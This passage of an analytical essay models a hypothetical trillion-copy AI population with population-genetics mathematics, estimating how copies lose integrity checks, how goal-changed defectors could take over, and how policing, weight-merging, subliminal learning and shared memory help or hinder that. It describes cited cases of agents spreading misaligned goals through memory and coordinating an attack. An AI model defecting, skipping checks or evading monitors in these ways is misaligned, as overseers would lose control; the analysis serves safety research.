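In a population with one parent per copy, an error that reduces copying by 1 percent lasts about 100 generations before selection removes it, so the total loss is about one copy. An error that reduces copying by 0.1 percent lasts ten times as long, so the total loss is the same. A mutator's disadvantage therefore equals the number of extra harmful errors it makes per copying, however serious each one is.

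As copying becomes more accurate, further improvements bring less benefit. In 2010 the geneticist Michael Lynch proposed that improvement stops when the remaining benefit is too small for selection to overcome drift, a limit he called the drift barrier. Random changes then tend to push the error rate back up, since there are more ways to break a repair system than to improve it. James and Jain (2015), in *Fixation probability of rare nonmutator and evolution of mutation rates*, calculate where the limit lies. If each error does substantial harm, and members of the population make an average of U harmful errors per copying, a variant that makes almost none has a chance of about 2U of taking over. A neutral variant in a population of size N has a chance of 1/N, so selection stops improving accuracy when U is around 1/N. If the effective population size, Ne, differs from N, the limit is around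 1/Ne.

Comparisons between species mostly support Lynch. *The divergence of mutation rates and spectra across the Tree of Life* (Lynch, Ali and colleagues) reports that mutation rates vary by three orders of magnitude and, within every major group of organisms, are lower in species with larger effective populations. But *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type* (de Manuel, Przeworski and colleagues, 2026) finds it less clear that the barrier explains differences among vertebrates. Lafond and colleagues describe a 2026 analysis by Weinstein and Roy in which generation time influenced both the mutation rate and effective population size, but effective population size had no independent effect on the mutation rate.

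Liu and Zhang challenge this idea most directly. They reasoned that if yeast were already at the barrier, random mutations should nearly always make its DNA copying less accurate. They let 96 lines of yeast accumulate mutations for about 1,500 generations, repeatedly restarting each line from a single cell so that selection had little effect. They had removed a repair gene to make mutations accumulate faster, and they restored it before measuring the lines' mutation rates. Of the 44 lines in their main comparison, 19 had significantly higher mutation rates than the original strain and 13 had significantly lower ones. In ten of those 13, the rate had fallen by at least half.

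They also compared observed rates with their estimates of the barrier:

| Species | Estimated barrier, harmful mutations per generation | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 8.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Baker's yeast | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.7 × 10⁻³ |
| Human | 0.15 | 2.9 |

Liu and Zhang think the most likely reason for the gap is that more accurate copying takes more time and energy, although their data can't rule out hitchhiking. Direct evidence for this trade-off is limited, and Lafond and colleagues consider it well supported only in RNA viruses, such as HIV, where more accurate copying is slower.

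In a large population of AI copies, the resources needed for accuracy are likely to limit error correction well before the drift barrier does. With an Ne of a trillion, selection could in principle favour a check that prevented one harmful error per trillion copyings, but only if the check used almost no resources.

### When skipping the check pays

Suppose that verifying a new copy takes 0.1 percent of the effort of copying, and that skipping it adds one harmful error per million copyings. A careless lineage then has an advantage of

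s = 0.001 − 0.000001 = 0.000999

or almost exactly 0.1 percent per generation. If copying errors disable the check once in a billion copyings, 1,000 careless copies appear each day in the running example, and their descendants make up half the population after about 38 years. Kowald's claim that less accurate probes copy themselves faster rests on the same trade-off.

In general, selection keeps a check only if the number of harmful errors it prevents per copying exceeds the share of copying effort it uses. "Harmful" here means harmful to copying, so an error that ruins the goal without slowing the copy down doesn't count against a lineage that skips the check. The timing also favours skipping the check, because the lineage saves effort immediately, while mild errors take many generations to build up to their full effect.

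Real checks could easily fail this test. Suppose one silent hardware error occurs per 100,000 copyings, and continuous checking adds 0.5 percent to the running time. Checking would then lose 500 times as much copying as it saved, even if every error were harmful.

Adding more layers of checks doesn't solve this. *Rapid evolution of mutation rate and spectrum* explains that selection acts on the total error rate, so an improvement in one repair system can weaken selection on the others. A second check behind a nearly perfect hash prevents almost no errors, and lineages that drop it save all the resources it used. The population could lose the second check long before the hash check failed.

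Copying from only 1,000 random sources a day would slow the decay, because an advantage of 0.1 percent is barely strong enough to overcome drift when the effective population size is about 1,000. Careless lineages would then take over about once every 1.2 million years.

### Refusing to run unverified copies

All of this assumes that a careless copy benefits from what it saves by skipping the check. Suppose instead that a separate machine calculates each new copy's hash before giving it any hardware, and blocks copies whose parents skipped the check. Blocking one in 1,000 of those copies would cancel the 0.1 percent advantage. Blocking one in ten would give careless lineages a disadvantage of about 10 percent and hold their number at about 10,000.

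*The Selfish Machine* argues that when intelligent agents choose which AIs to multiply, even a ruthless market need not favour selfish ones, although AIs that reproduced without human supervision could be a grave danger. The refusal rule also works through deliberate selection, and only while someone enforces it.

If the copies themselves do the inspecting, a lineage can save effort by stopping. Suppose they inspect 1 percent of new copies, and each inspection takes as much effort as before. A lineage that stops inspecting gains 0.001 percent, so the population needs a second rule against stopping, and then a third against ignoring the second. *Deconfusing AI and evolution* raises a similar regress about an AI controller, where something has to correct the controller's errors and something else has to correct the corrector's. One answer it gives is redundancy, which could make the controller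 immutable.

Redundancy protects well against random damage, but not against a lineage that benefits from dropping the inspections. To stop such a lineage, the final check has to run on machines whose number doesn't depend on how fast any lineage copies itself. Operators would still have to replace those machines as they wore out and compare the replacements with a trusted design.

### Would an agent pay to prevent mutation?

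The post *Intelligence or evolution* asks whether the future will be better explained by what someone wanted or by what selection favoured. One reader argued in the comments that evolution would stop mattering among superintelligences. The reader reasoned that an AI would gladly devote 0.001 percent of its resources to error correction if that prevented every future mutation, because having many of its descendants turn against its goals would be far worse. Suppressing evolution would therefore be a useful step towards almost any goal.

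This argument is convincing for one agent that controls all its copies. The agent compares the tiny amount of resources that error correction uses with the possible loss of everything it values, and it can make every copy run the correction.

When copies compete, however, those that skip the check gain the 0.001 percent that checking uses. If skipping it still adds one harmful error per million copyings, careless lineages have a net advantage of 0.0009 percent. They would reach half the population in about 2,800 years, a short time for an institution meant to last a trillion. The other copies' willingness to keep checking doesn't prevent this, because the careless lineages began by accident.

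But a copy that has lost only its check still has the original goal. If it found the fault, it would have the same reason as any other loyal copy to repair it, even if that slowed its copying. Bacteria with a broken repair gene can't do this. So the commenter's argument can also hold for a large population, provided its members share a goal and regularly test one another's checks. The argument fails if the fault also stops copies from noticing or accepting the need for repair, or if the copies already have different goals.

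### Losing the check first

A careless copy's descendants are more likely to become defectors, though the copy itself isn't one yet. Suppose again that a copy has to lose its loyalty and then its monitor to become a defector, so that a takeover starts about once every 27,000 years.

If losing the file check made each change 1,000 times as likely, its chance would rise from one in a billion to one in a million per copying. Increases this large happen in nature. Ramiro, Durão and colleagues (2020) traced a roughly thousandfold rise in the mutation rate of *E. coli* in mouse guts to damage in the proofreading part of the enzyme that copies DNA (*Low mutational load and high mutation rate variation in gut commensal bacteria*).

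Since defection needs both changes, a careless copy is 1,000 × 1,000, or a million, times as likely as a normal one to start a takeover. If M copies are careless, and half-changed copies still have a 10 percent disadvantage and fully changed ones a 1 percent chance of lasting, careless copies start takeovers at a rate of

M × 10⁻⁶ × (10⁻⁶ / 0.1) × 0.01 = M × 10⁻¹³

per day. Normal copies together start them at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per day, so a million careless copies among a trillion are enough to double the risk.

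If errors disable the check once in a billion copyings, the outcome depends on how well careless copies multiply:

| Effect of losing the check on copying | Number of careless copies | Average wait for a takeover to start |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent disadvantage | About 10,000 | About 27,000 years |
| None | Grows by 1,000 a day | About 340 years |
| 0.1 percent advantage | Grows faster and faster | About 24 years |
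| Every copy has already lost it | 1 trillion | 10 days |

In the third case, only about one copy in 180 would be careless after 24 years. The result doesn't depend much on the thousandfold figure. *Phenotype switching of the mutation rate facilitates adaptive evolution* notes that most damage to a cell's DNA-copying enzyme raises the mutation rate only 10- to 100-fold. With a hundredfold increase, the wait in the third case would still be only about 38 years, because careless lineages need most of that time to spread.

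The same study models populations that need two mutations to adapt, and finds that the speed of adaptation depends mostly on how common mutators with one of those mutations already are. In the second case in the table, after 340 years, about 1,250 copies would have lost both the file check and their loyalty, and about 10,000 would have lost only their loyalty. The smaller group would still produce about 125 times as many takeovers as the larger one, because each of its members is 1,000 times as likely to lose its monitor too.

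As the winning line spread, the missing check would spread with it, just as broken repair genes spread in Lenski's bacteria, so later changes to the goal would also come faster. Operators can look for missing checks long before any copy defects. If they tested the file checks of three million randomly chosen copies and found them all working, they could be 95 percent confident that fewer than one copy in a million lacked a working check.

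## Can the loyal majority suppress defectors, as genomes suppress selfish genes?

If no operators are left to test the checks, the loyal copies have to find and remove defectors themselves. Genes have often evolved to do something similar. They suppress selfish genetic elements, which are stretches of DNA that spread through a species even though they harm the organisms that carry them.

Transposons, one kind of selfish gene, insert extra copies of themselves at new places in the genome, so the carrier's offspring inherit more of them. An animal with two versions of a gene normally passes each version to half its offspring, but a segregation distorter, another kind of selfish gene, gets into more than half, often by killing the sperm that lack it.

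Suppose a distorter reaches 90 percent of a carrier's offspring instead of 50 percent, and carriers have a fraction c fewer offspring than other animals. While the distorter is rare, nearly every carrier has one distorter and one normal version, so the number of distorters changes each generation by a factor of

(0.9 / 0.5) × (1 − c) = 1.8 × (1 − c)

The distorter spreads if this factor is above 1, which requires c to be below 4/9, or about 44 percent. If c is 20 percent, the factor is 1.44, and a distorter that starts at one in a million makes up half of all versions within 40 generations. It keeps spreading until every animal has two copies. Its advantage then disappears because no other version is left, but every animal still has 20 percent fewer offspring.

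### The parliament of genes

In 1971 the biologist Egbert Leigh proposed a reason why distorters rarely get that far. A gene on another chromosome doesn't benefit from the distortion, because it is no more likely than usual to be in the surviving sperm. But it is passed on less often when its carrier has fewer offspring, so a variant that suppresses the distorter tends to spread. Nearly all of an organism's genes are in this position, and Leigh called them a "parliament of genes" in which the majority overrules a selfish member.

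Scott and West (2019), in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, turned this into a model. Their distorter changes some trait of the organism, such as the ratio of sons to daughters. A bigger change gets the distorter into more offspring but also costs the organism more. Once every individual carries the distorter, a suppressor that costs its carrier a fraction e multiplies each generation by

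(1 − e) / (1 − c)

The suppressor therefore spreads whenever suppression lowers fitness less than distortion does. If the distorter lowers fitness by 20 percent and the suppressor by 1 percent, the suppressor has a 24 percent advantage. If the distorter lowers fitness by only 0.5 percent, the same suppressor is at a disadvantage and the distorter stays, though it does little harm. Scott and West also found that selection tends to make distorters stronger, because stronger ones are passed to more offspring, until they do enough harm for suppressors to spread.

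In a second version of the model, new distorters and suppressors keep arising across the genome. If a fraction θ of the genes would benefit from the distortion, and distorters and suppressors arise equally easily, the average distortion over time is about θ/(1 − θ) of its full strength. Scott and West estimate that about 4 percent of the genes in human females would benefit from a surplus of daughters, which would keep the average distortion at about 4 percent of its full strength. A larger genome or a higher mutation rate doesn't change this average, because it makes distorters and suppressors arise more often in equal proportion.

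However, *Mendel's First Law* (Veller, 2022) shows that weak distorters are often opposed by nearby genes on the same chromosome pair, which are themselves passed on less often when the distorter succeeds. If a distorter is passed to 52.5 percent of offspring, a suppressor on another chromosome is only about a tenth as likely to become established as one right beside the distorter's position.

Cook, Bull and Gomulkiewicz (2022), in *Gene drive escape from resistance depends on mechanism and ecology*, modelled distorters that engineers might release to reduce pests. A moderately harmful one could take over before a suppressor on another chromosome became common, even if the suppressor was present from the start and did not itself reduce fitness. Two such distorters together could do more harm than any single one that escaped suppression, reducing fitness by up to 70 percent. The harm from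 several weak distorters can therefore add up, even though each may be nearly harmless alone.

### How well do genomes do it?

In the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, a distorter called Segregation Distorter can pass to nearly all of a male's offspring, yet its frequency remains below 10 percent in every population. Chang, Handler and colleagues (2025), in *Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter*, crossed it into 90 strains from North Carolina. Of the 88 strains with a target vulnerable to it, 74 carried at least one suppressor. Males with the distorter and one strong suppressor had about 225 offspring each, compared with 104 for males without that suppressor.

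Suppression can also spread quickly. *Ancient gene drives* (Price, Verspoor and Wedell, 2019) describes a distorter called *Paris* that spread across Africa in another fruit fly over two decades and left populations with too few males. Suppressors followed only years later and restored the balance between the sexes.

Some suppressors are altered copies of the distorter they act against. *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive* (Presgraves, Dawe and colleagues, 2026) describes one such copy. Cells turn its RNA into small interfering RNAs, short strands that match the distorter's RNA and silence it.

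Flies use a related system of short RNAs against transposons, but it doesn't always start in time. Selvaraju, Wierzbicki and Kofler (2024), in *Experimentally evolving Drosophila erecta populations*, introduced a transposon into three populations of 250 flies. Two populations developed the defence by about generation 20 and ended up with 27 and 37 copies of the transposon per set of chromosomes. The third never developed it, had 151 copies by generation 48, and nearly died out soon after generation 60, when too few females emerged.

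*Rapid emergence of non-autonomous elements may stop P-element invasions* (Beaumont, Selvaraju and colleagues, 2025) describes a population that escaped a transposon invasion without any such defence. Broken transposons, which depend on an enzyme that intact ones make, multiplied until few intact ones were left. The paper also reports that transposons make up between 3 percent of the genome (in yeast) and 78 percent (in Antarctic krill). Silenced transposons slowly accumulate errors and stop working, so some of this DNA is left over from invasions that ended long ago.

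The hardest case for Leigh's argument is a distorter in the fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*. Males that carry it have only daughters, and it has driven laboratory populations to extinction. It is more than a million years old, yet researchers have looked for suppressors since the 1940s and found none. Even so, its frequency in the wild has stayed stable for about 80 years, at up to 30 percent near the US-Mexico border. Price and colleagues suggest that it evolved in response to past suppressors for so long that it became too complex to suppress easily, but nobody has tested this.

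Suppression therefore requires a suppressor mutation to arise, and Scott and West's first model assumes that one does. Without one, a distorter can persist or destroy the population, no matter how strongly selection would favour a suppressor.

### Advantages and blind spots of AI copies

A loyal AI copy that recognised a new kind of defector could write a detection rule and send it to all the others within a day, unless they were too far apart for fast communication. A genome has to wait for a chance mutation to produce a suppressor gene. Loyal copies could inspect a new copy's code and weights before running it, whereas a suppressor gene spreads only after a selfish gene has begun to do harm. They could also remove a copy whose changed goal does not affect any copy's replication. Selection would never favour a suppressor gene against such a change, but copies that care about the original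 goal would have a reason to act.

The loyal copies' main weakness as inspectors is that they are identical, so even a trillion of them looking at the same evidence would all miss the same defectors. By contrast, Chang and colleagues found suppressors on several chromosomes, and more than one kind on the X chromosome alone, so if a distorter gets past one, another may still suppress it. The population could instead run several approved versions, each with its own hash and a separately developed detector, though checking copies would then be less simple than comparing them all with one original.

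### The share at which policing fails

If only loyal copies police, policing weakens as defectors become common. As before, let a be the defectors' growth advantage without policing, and d the fraction that policing catches per generation when nearly every copy is loyal. If defectors make up a share p, the fraction caught falls to d(1 − p), so

s = (1 + a)(1 − d(1 − p)) − 1

Defectors shrink only while the fraction caught is above a/(1 + a), the threshold for rare defectors. Setting s to zero gives the tipping share:

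p* = 1 − a / ((1 + a)d)

Take a = 5 percent and d = 14.3 percent, which gives rare defectors a 10 percent disadvantage. The tipping share is then two-thirds.

| Defectors' share of copies | Defectors caught each day | s |
|---|---|---|
| Almost 0 | 14.3% | −10% |
| 30% | 10% | −5.5% |
| 60% | 5.7% | −1% |
| 66.7% | 4.8% | 0 |
| 80% | 2.9% | +2% |
| Almost 100% | Almost 0 | +5% |

Defectors decline towards their usual 10,000 if they make up less than two-thirds of the population, but they take over if they make up more, even though the loyal copies follow the same rules as before. The decline is slow just below two-thirds. Defectors starting at 60 percent would take about three months to fall to 1 percent.

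The tipping share depends heavily on how strong policing is to begin with. If policing normally catches 5 percent of defectors a day, it still keeps them rare, but the tipping share is only 4.8 percent.

The tipping share also depends on the rules for removal. Suppose three randomly chosen copies must all agree to remove a suspect, and defectors always vote against removal. Requiring unanimity protects loyal copies from false accusations, but it lowers the tipping share from 67 to 31 percent. A majority vote lowers it only to 61 percent. If defectors also remove loyal copies, and are as effective for their share of the population as loyal copies are for theirs, the tipping share is 34 percent.

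Ordinary errors would not bring defectors near these shares, but a lapse in policing could. If policing stopped completely, defectors would pass two-thirds after about 369 days, and by then it would be too late to restore the old rules. If the tipping share were 34 percent instead, the deadline would come only about four weeks earlier, because defectors would be multiplying quickly by that stage. Noticing the lapse early would therefore help much more than raising the tipping share.

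### Who does the policing?

A fly with a suppressor gene has more offspring, so the gene spreads. But when a loyal AI copy removes a defector, it frees a place that any other copy can fill. Its own lineage puts in all the effort and gets about a trillionth of the benefit. Economists call this a free-rider problem, because each copy does better by leaving the work to others.

Loyal copies might police anyway because they care about the goal. But copying errors can produce slackers, which keep the original goal and stop policing. If one copying in a billion produces a slacker, and the effort slackers save lets them copy themselves 1 percent faster, they would make up half the population after about four and a half years, the same time defectors with that advantage would take.

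If a fraction f of the loyal copies are slackers, d in the formula for the tipping share becomes d(1 − f). The tipping share falls from two-thirds to one-third when half of the loyal copies are slackers, and to zero when two-thirds are, at which point even a single defector's line can spread. This calculation ignores the small difference in copying speed between slackers and the rest. Slackers would grow from half to two-thirds in about ten weeks, so a population could lose most of its protection quickly while almost every copy was still loyal.

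Rewarding copies with extra successors for each defector they catch would not work well. A trillion copies would make only about 1,500 catches a day, so each catch would have to bring almost seven million extra successors to make up for a 1 percent loss of copying. Any copy that learned to make false accusations, or to create defectors and report them, would multiply enormously.

The operators could remove the advantage of slacking by giving every copy the same number of successors, however much work it did. They could also stage offences and refuse to make successors from copies that fail to report them. Testing each copy once every 100 days on average would cancel the slackers' 1 percent advantage. Testing every 50 days would put them at a disadvantage of about 1 percent and hold their number at around 100,000. Like the final file check, these tests would have to run on machines outside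 the population.

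## What changes when copies merge or share memories?

In every model so far, each copy has had one parent, so a changed goal could spread only through its carrier's own successors. Engineers already combine AI systems in three ways that break this rule:

- they average the weights of several models;
- they add separately trained modules to a finished model;
- they let running agents read one another's notes or learn from one another's output.

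If copies merge or share memories, a defector's change could reach copies that don't descend from the defector. Mixing with loyal copies could also dilute or remove the change.

### What recombination does to genes

In sexual species, offspring inherit a mixture of their parents' genomes, which biologists call recombination. Recombination can restore undamaged genomes, which stops Muller's ratchet, and separate a useful mutation from harmful ones in the same genome. It can also bring together useful mutations that arose in different individuals, whereas without recombination they have to arise in the same lineage, as Neher, Shraiman and Fisher (2011) explain in *Rate of Adaptation in Large Sexual Populations*. But recombination also breaks up combinations of genes that work only together, a drawback that *Multidimensional Epistasis and the Transitory Advantage of Sex* calls recombination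 load.

Mixing can therefore help or hinder a defection that needs two changes. Weissman, Feldman and Fisher (2010) calculate the net effect in *The Rate of Fitness-Valley Crossing in Sexual Populations*. In their model, s is the advantage of having both changes, and r is the chance that a new individual inherits the two genes from different parents. While the pair is rare, its carriers nearly always mix with individuals that have neither change, so the pair grows at a rate of about s − r. It can spread easily only if r is below s. Both changes take over the population soonest when r is about s/2.

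In one of their examples, the population is 100 million, the pair has a 5 percent advantage, and each change alone has a 0.005 percent disadvantage. Compared with no mixing, the best rate of mixing makes the crossing about 20 times faster, while frequent mixing makes it about 200 times slower. *FFPopSim* (2012) reports a similar limit for a combination of four changes, where crossing becomes essentially impossible once the recombination rate exceeds the combination's benefit.

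Suppose that AI copies store their goal and their monitor in separate files, and that 0.5 percent of new copies take the two files from different parents. If a changed goal or a broken monitor alone puts a copy at a 10 percent disadvantage, about 10,000 copies in a trillion have the changed goal and another 10,000 have the broken monitor. These copies are so rare that they hardly ever mix with each other. Mixing produces a copy with both changes about once every 5,500 years, while a second error in a copy that already has one change produces one every 140 years. If the two changes together give a 1 percent advantage, mixing would also halve their chance of surviving, so the wait for a takeover would roughly double, from 14,000 to 27,000 years.

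If half of all new copies took their files from different parents, a copy with both changes would lose the combination in half of its successors, and a 1 percent advantage could not make up for that. The combination could then spread only if one of the single changes became common by luck despite policing, which practically never happens in a population this large. But this protection would fail if defectors stopped mixing with loyal copies, because a defector that accepted files only from its own line would keep both changes.

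The protection also depends on policing the half-changed copies. If these copies are neutral, rare mixing cuts the average wait from about 24 years to 12, but frequent mixing leaves it roughly unchanged.

### Averaging weights is blending inheritance

An offspring either inherits a particular version of a gene or doesn't. Averaging the weights of two models instead gives the new model half of each parent's differences. This is called blending inheritance, and many biologists thought all inheritance worked this way before the rise of genetics.

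Suppose that one weight has variance V across the population. If each new copy averages two independent parents with values x and y, the new variance is

Var((x + y)/2) = (V + V)/4 = V/2

Each round of averaging halves the variance among copies, so ten rounds reduce it by a factor of 2¹⁰, or about a thousand. If new errors add an amount m each round, the variance V settles at 2m, where V = V/2 + m. By Price's equation, selection is weaker when copies differ less, so averaging makes the population more stable.

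Averaging one deviant copy with k − 1 unchanged copies reduces its change to 1/k of the original size. In a population of constant size where every copy has two parents, each copy is a parent of two others on average. Each round therefore halves the size of a change and doubles the number of copies that carry it. Unless its line dies out early, after somewhat more than 40 rounds nearly all of a trillion copies have about a trillionth of the original change. Kimura's formula doesn't apply, because no variant takes over the population intact and almost every surviving deviation leaves a trace in nearly every copy. Independent traces mostly cancel out, but if all the copies learn the same bad habit from their users, averaging preserves it in full.

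In 2022, Wortsman and colleagues averaged the weights of several fine-tuned versions of one model into a "model soup", which was often more accurate than the best single version. Copies of one AI also have the same starting point, so their weights should be relatively easy to average.

However, behaviour doesn't always change in proportion to the weights. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) blended each of two models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B, with its own untuned version in proportions from 10 to 90 percent. A score for avoiding toxic text fell and then levelled off near that of the untuned model, while scores for hazardous knowledge stayed nearly flat. *BYOL* (2026) merged a general model with a specialist in Chichewa, an African language. The merged model's English was best when the specialist made up 30 percent of the blend.

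Such thresholds determine whether dilution works. Suppose a copy defects whenever it has at least 20 percent of a changed goal. One defector would produce about two half-strength carriers and then four quarter-strength ones, all of which would defect. The behaviour would disappear only in the third round, when each carrier had 12.5 percent of the goal. With a threshold of 1 percent, it would last for six rounds and reach about 64 copies. If those copies mixed with each other instead of with loyal copies, the dilution would stop.

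Blending with the original is a better safeguard than blending copies with each other. If operators move every copy's weights 10 percent of the way back to the master file each round, any deviation falls below 1 percent of its original size after 44 rounds, even if every copy has it. Some experiments support this. Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues found in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* that simple blending with an aligned model made specialist models safer and kept them useful. The merged models in *BYOL* closely matched the general model on bias and toxicity, while the unmerged specialists scored worst. In a long-lived population, however, each round would also erase a tenth of whatever useful knowledge the copies had gained, unless the operators stored it elsewhere. *SafeMERGE* reduces this loss by merging only the layers that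 have moved away from safe behaviour.

### Adding trained modules

Engineers can also subtract the original model's weights from those of a specialist model derived from it, then add the difference to another model. *When Skills Meet Safety* (2026) describes people adding mathematical, coding or medical skills this way without further training, and reports that public sites host tens of thousands of merged models.

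A module added at full strength behaves more like a gene that bacteria pass to their neighbours. If it contains a changed goal, that goal can spread because the module is useful, even if the goal puts its carriers at a disadvantage. Suppose policing gives carriers a 10 percent disadvantage, but operators add the module to b other copies per carrier each day. The net growth rate, b − 0.1, then replaces s in the formula for the chance of takeover. At b = 0.11, a change that would otherwise have practically no chance of spreading has about the same chance as one with a 1 percent advantage.

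Operators may find it hard to take the skill without the goal, because the module contains every difference in the weights, including those unrelated to the skill. According to *When Skills Meet Safety*, Hammoud and colleagues showed in 2024 that naively merging skill models into an aligned model makes it less safe.

Testing models separately before merging them isn't enough either. In *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026), researchers deliberately altered models so that each still refused harmful requests on its own, but merging them raised the rate of harmful answers to as high as 85.4 percent in tests on nine models and four merging methods. Random errors would be far less likely to produce such a pair, but operators would still need to test every merged model as a new model.

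Modules can also make policing easier. If they all come from a small library of hashed files, operators have few files to inspect. Operators may also be able to subtract a bad module once they find it, but subtraction can remove good training too. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that subtracting the changes made by safety training can recover an unaligned model.

### Learning from another copy's output

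A model trained on another model's output can acquire that model's traits, even when the output seems unrelated to them. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In one experiment, they instructed a teacher model to love a particular animal and had it generate lists of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers sometimes came to prefer the same animal.

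Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that subliminal learning is fragile. LoRA trains a small adapter added to the model and leaves the original weights unchanged. In their tests, the effect depended on the size of the adapter and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on context. One student model chose wolves in 50 percent of its answers when it had the same background instructions as in training, but in only 13 percent when it had none.

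Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) dispute part of this in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, where they found the effect in a small model after training all its weights. They also measured how much it depends on similarity between teacher and student:

| Teacher and student (160-million-weight Pythia models) | Runs in which the student beat every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
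| Same model | 97% | 35 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |

The strongest of these gains often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability, and the traits were mostly preferences for animals. These results fall well short of showing that a competent defecting goal would transfer. Still, copies of one AI are in the top row, where transfer is strongest.

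If copies learned from the pooled output of a trillion others, one defector would supply only a tiny share of the data, so its influence would probably be diluted much as in averaging. A single teacher with a million students would be much riskier, because a change in the teacher could reach all of them in one round. Removing suspicious text wouldn't reliably prevent this, since the students in these experiments saw only numbers. Comparing hashes wouldn't help either, because learning is supposed to change the students' weights. Operators could reduce the risk by using only verified copies of the original as teachers.

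### Shared memory works like an infection

A copy that reads a defector's notes might adopt the defector's goal without any change to its own weights. The goal then spreads to another copy even if defectors are copied no more often than other copies, and both copies' weights could still match the hash of the original weights.

Suppose that each carrier exposes c other copies a day, that a fraction q of them adopt its goal, and that correction takes T days on average. While carriers are rare, each one converts

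R = c × q × T

others before correction. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) derive the same quantity from the mathematics of epidemics in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*. If R is below 1, one carrier leads to 1 + R + R² + …, or 1/(1 − R), carriers in total, including itself. If R is above 1, the goal can spread through the population.

The chance that a single carrier starts a lasting spread can be calculated using the gambler's game in Moran's model. If correction is equally likely at every moment, a gain of one carrier is R times as likely as a loss, and the chance of a lasting spread is 1 − 1/R. With R = 2, the chance is one half. In the same model, a defector that relies on a 1 percent copying advantage has about a 1 percent chance.

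In the running example, suppose that each carrier converts 0.2 others a day, that errors add 1,000 new carriers a day, and that corrected copies can be converted again:

| Average time to correction | R | Carriers in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 0.4 | 3,300 |
| 4 days | 0.8 | 20,000 |
| 5 days | 1 | 71 million |
| 6 days | 1.2 | 167 billion |
| 10 days | 2 | 500 billion |

In the last row, the number of carriers passes 250 billion in about six months. Making errors ten times rarer would delay this by only 23 days, while halving the time to correction would prevent most of the spread.

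The goal doesn't reach every copy in this model, because correction is equally fast however many copies carry it. If loyal copies do the correcting, T lengthens as loyal copies become rarer, and the goal could take over completely.

### How easily do agents influence each other?

Wu and colleagues tested whether agents would continue another agent's unsafe work. Across 20 scenarios and four models, agents carried out prohibited actions in 0–5 percent of normal tasks, but in 40–95 percent after inheriting an unfinished unsafe task. They produced the unsafe work deliberately and ran each scenario once per condition. They measured something close to q but did not show a self-sustaining outbreak.

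Real agents have already shared plans on a large scale. Wu and colleagues cite an investigation of OpenAI agents that used an unauthorised message board in 2026. According to the investigation, the board had about 1,200 participants and more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether the agents told each other about the board or found it independently.

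Other experiments measured spread directly, with mixed results. In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), content spread through shared documents and reached 60–80 percent of the agents in the larger simulations, in chains of up to eight steps. In *Mind Viruses* (2026), some ideas failed to reach even the first new agent, while others remained in files after the agents' working memory was gone. Researchers had optimised this material to spread, so an accidental change of goal would probably spread less well.

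Agents can also influence each other unintentionally. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) found that ordinary agents became more antisocial after playing games with other agents. Repeating their original instructions often made this worse, but reinforcing the models' existing traits helped. Reminding a copy of its goal may therefore not correct its behavior.

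*Contagion Networks* (2026) measured how strongly one agent's preferences in judging answers affected another's. Between agents built on the same model, the coefficients were 0.14–0.30, so an influence would fade along a chain. Earlier work found coefficients of 0.85–1.3 for one pair of different models. Using several different versions of an AI might therefore limit subliminal learning without limiting the spread of ideas through text. Even weak influences can add up in a network, since an agent that affects ten others with a strength of 0.2 each has a total effect of 2.

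### Cleaning the memory as well as the copy

If new copies read the old copies' notes, T can exceed one day even when operators replace every copy daily. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that had been given misaligned goals and saved them for later agents to pursue, including agents running on different models. When researchers disabled the memory system, some agents passed on their goals through shared files instead. To estimate R, operators would have to count every copy that reads a note before someone deletes it, including copies started after the one that wrote it was replaced.

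A shared memory store makes both infection and correction faster. *Always-On Agents* (2026) warns that bad information can spread through a shared store faster than checks on individual agents can contain it, because every agent trusts the store. But loyal copies can also use the store to warn everyone at once, and operators can search it more easily than a trillion private memories. If it records who wrote and read each note, operators can trace a changed goal to its source and reset every copy that read it. Wu and colleagues recommend recording who wrote each note, and suggest that agents should need fresh permission before carrying out any consequential action inherited from another agent.

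## What changes when the copies are spread among the stars?

Loyal copies can warn each other about a defector within a day only if they are close together. A population built to last a trillion years would eventually have to move to other stars, as Ellery notes of any civilisation that wants to outlive its star. The copies around each star would mostly replace themselves locally and only occasionally travel to another. Biologists call a set of partly separate populations like this a metapopulation.

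Suppose the trillion copies in the running example live in 1,000 settlements of a billion each, and every settlement receives one travelling copy a century from another. These numbers are also illustrations.

### Distance slows a takeover without preventing it

In 1970 Takeo Maruyama showed that splitting a population this way hardly changes the chance that one defector's line takes over, as long as each settlement sends out as many copies as it receives. Barton (1993), in *The probability of fixation of a favoured allele in a subdivided population*, uses a two-stage argument, which he traces to Slatkin and Lande, that makes it easy to see why:

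1. The defector's line first has to take over its own settlement of n copies. By Kimura's formula, the chance is (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2ns)).
2. Travelling defectors can then take over loyal settlements, and loyal travellers can win back settlements that defectors hold. The first happens about e^(2ns) times as often as the second. This is the gambler's game from Moran's model, with D settlements to win, so the chance is (1 − e^(−2ns)) / (1 − e^(−2nsD)).

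Multiplying the two cancels the middle terms. Since n times D is N, the product is (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns)), which is Kimura's formula for a population that was never split.

A takeover takes much longer when the copies are spread among the stars. A settlement of defectors sends out one traveller a century, and with a 1 percent advantage, about 2 percent of those travellers start a line that lasts. Each settlement therefore takes over another about every 5,000 years, and defectors take over all 1,000 in roughly 70,000 years, compared with 15 years in a well-mixed population. With no advantage, a takeover would take about 100 trillion years instead of 5.5 billion.

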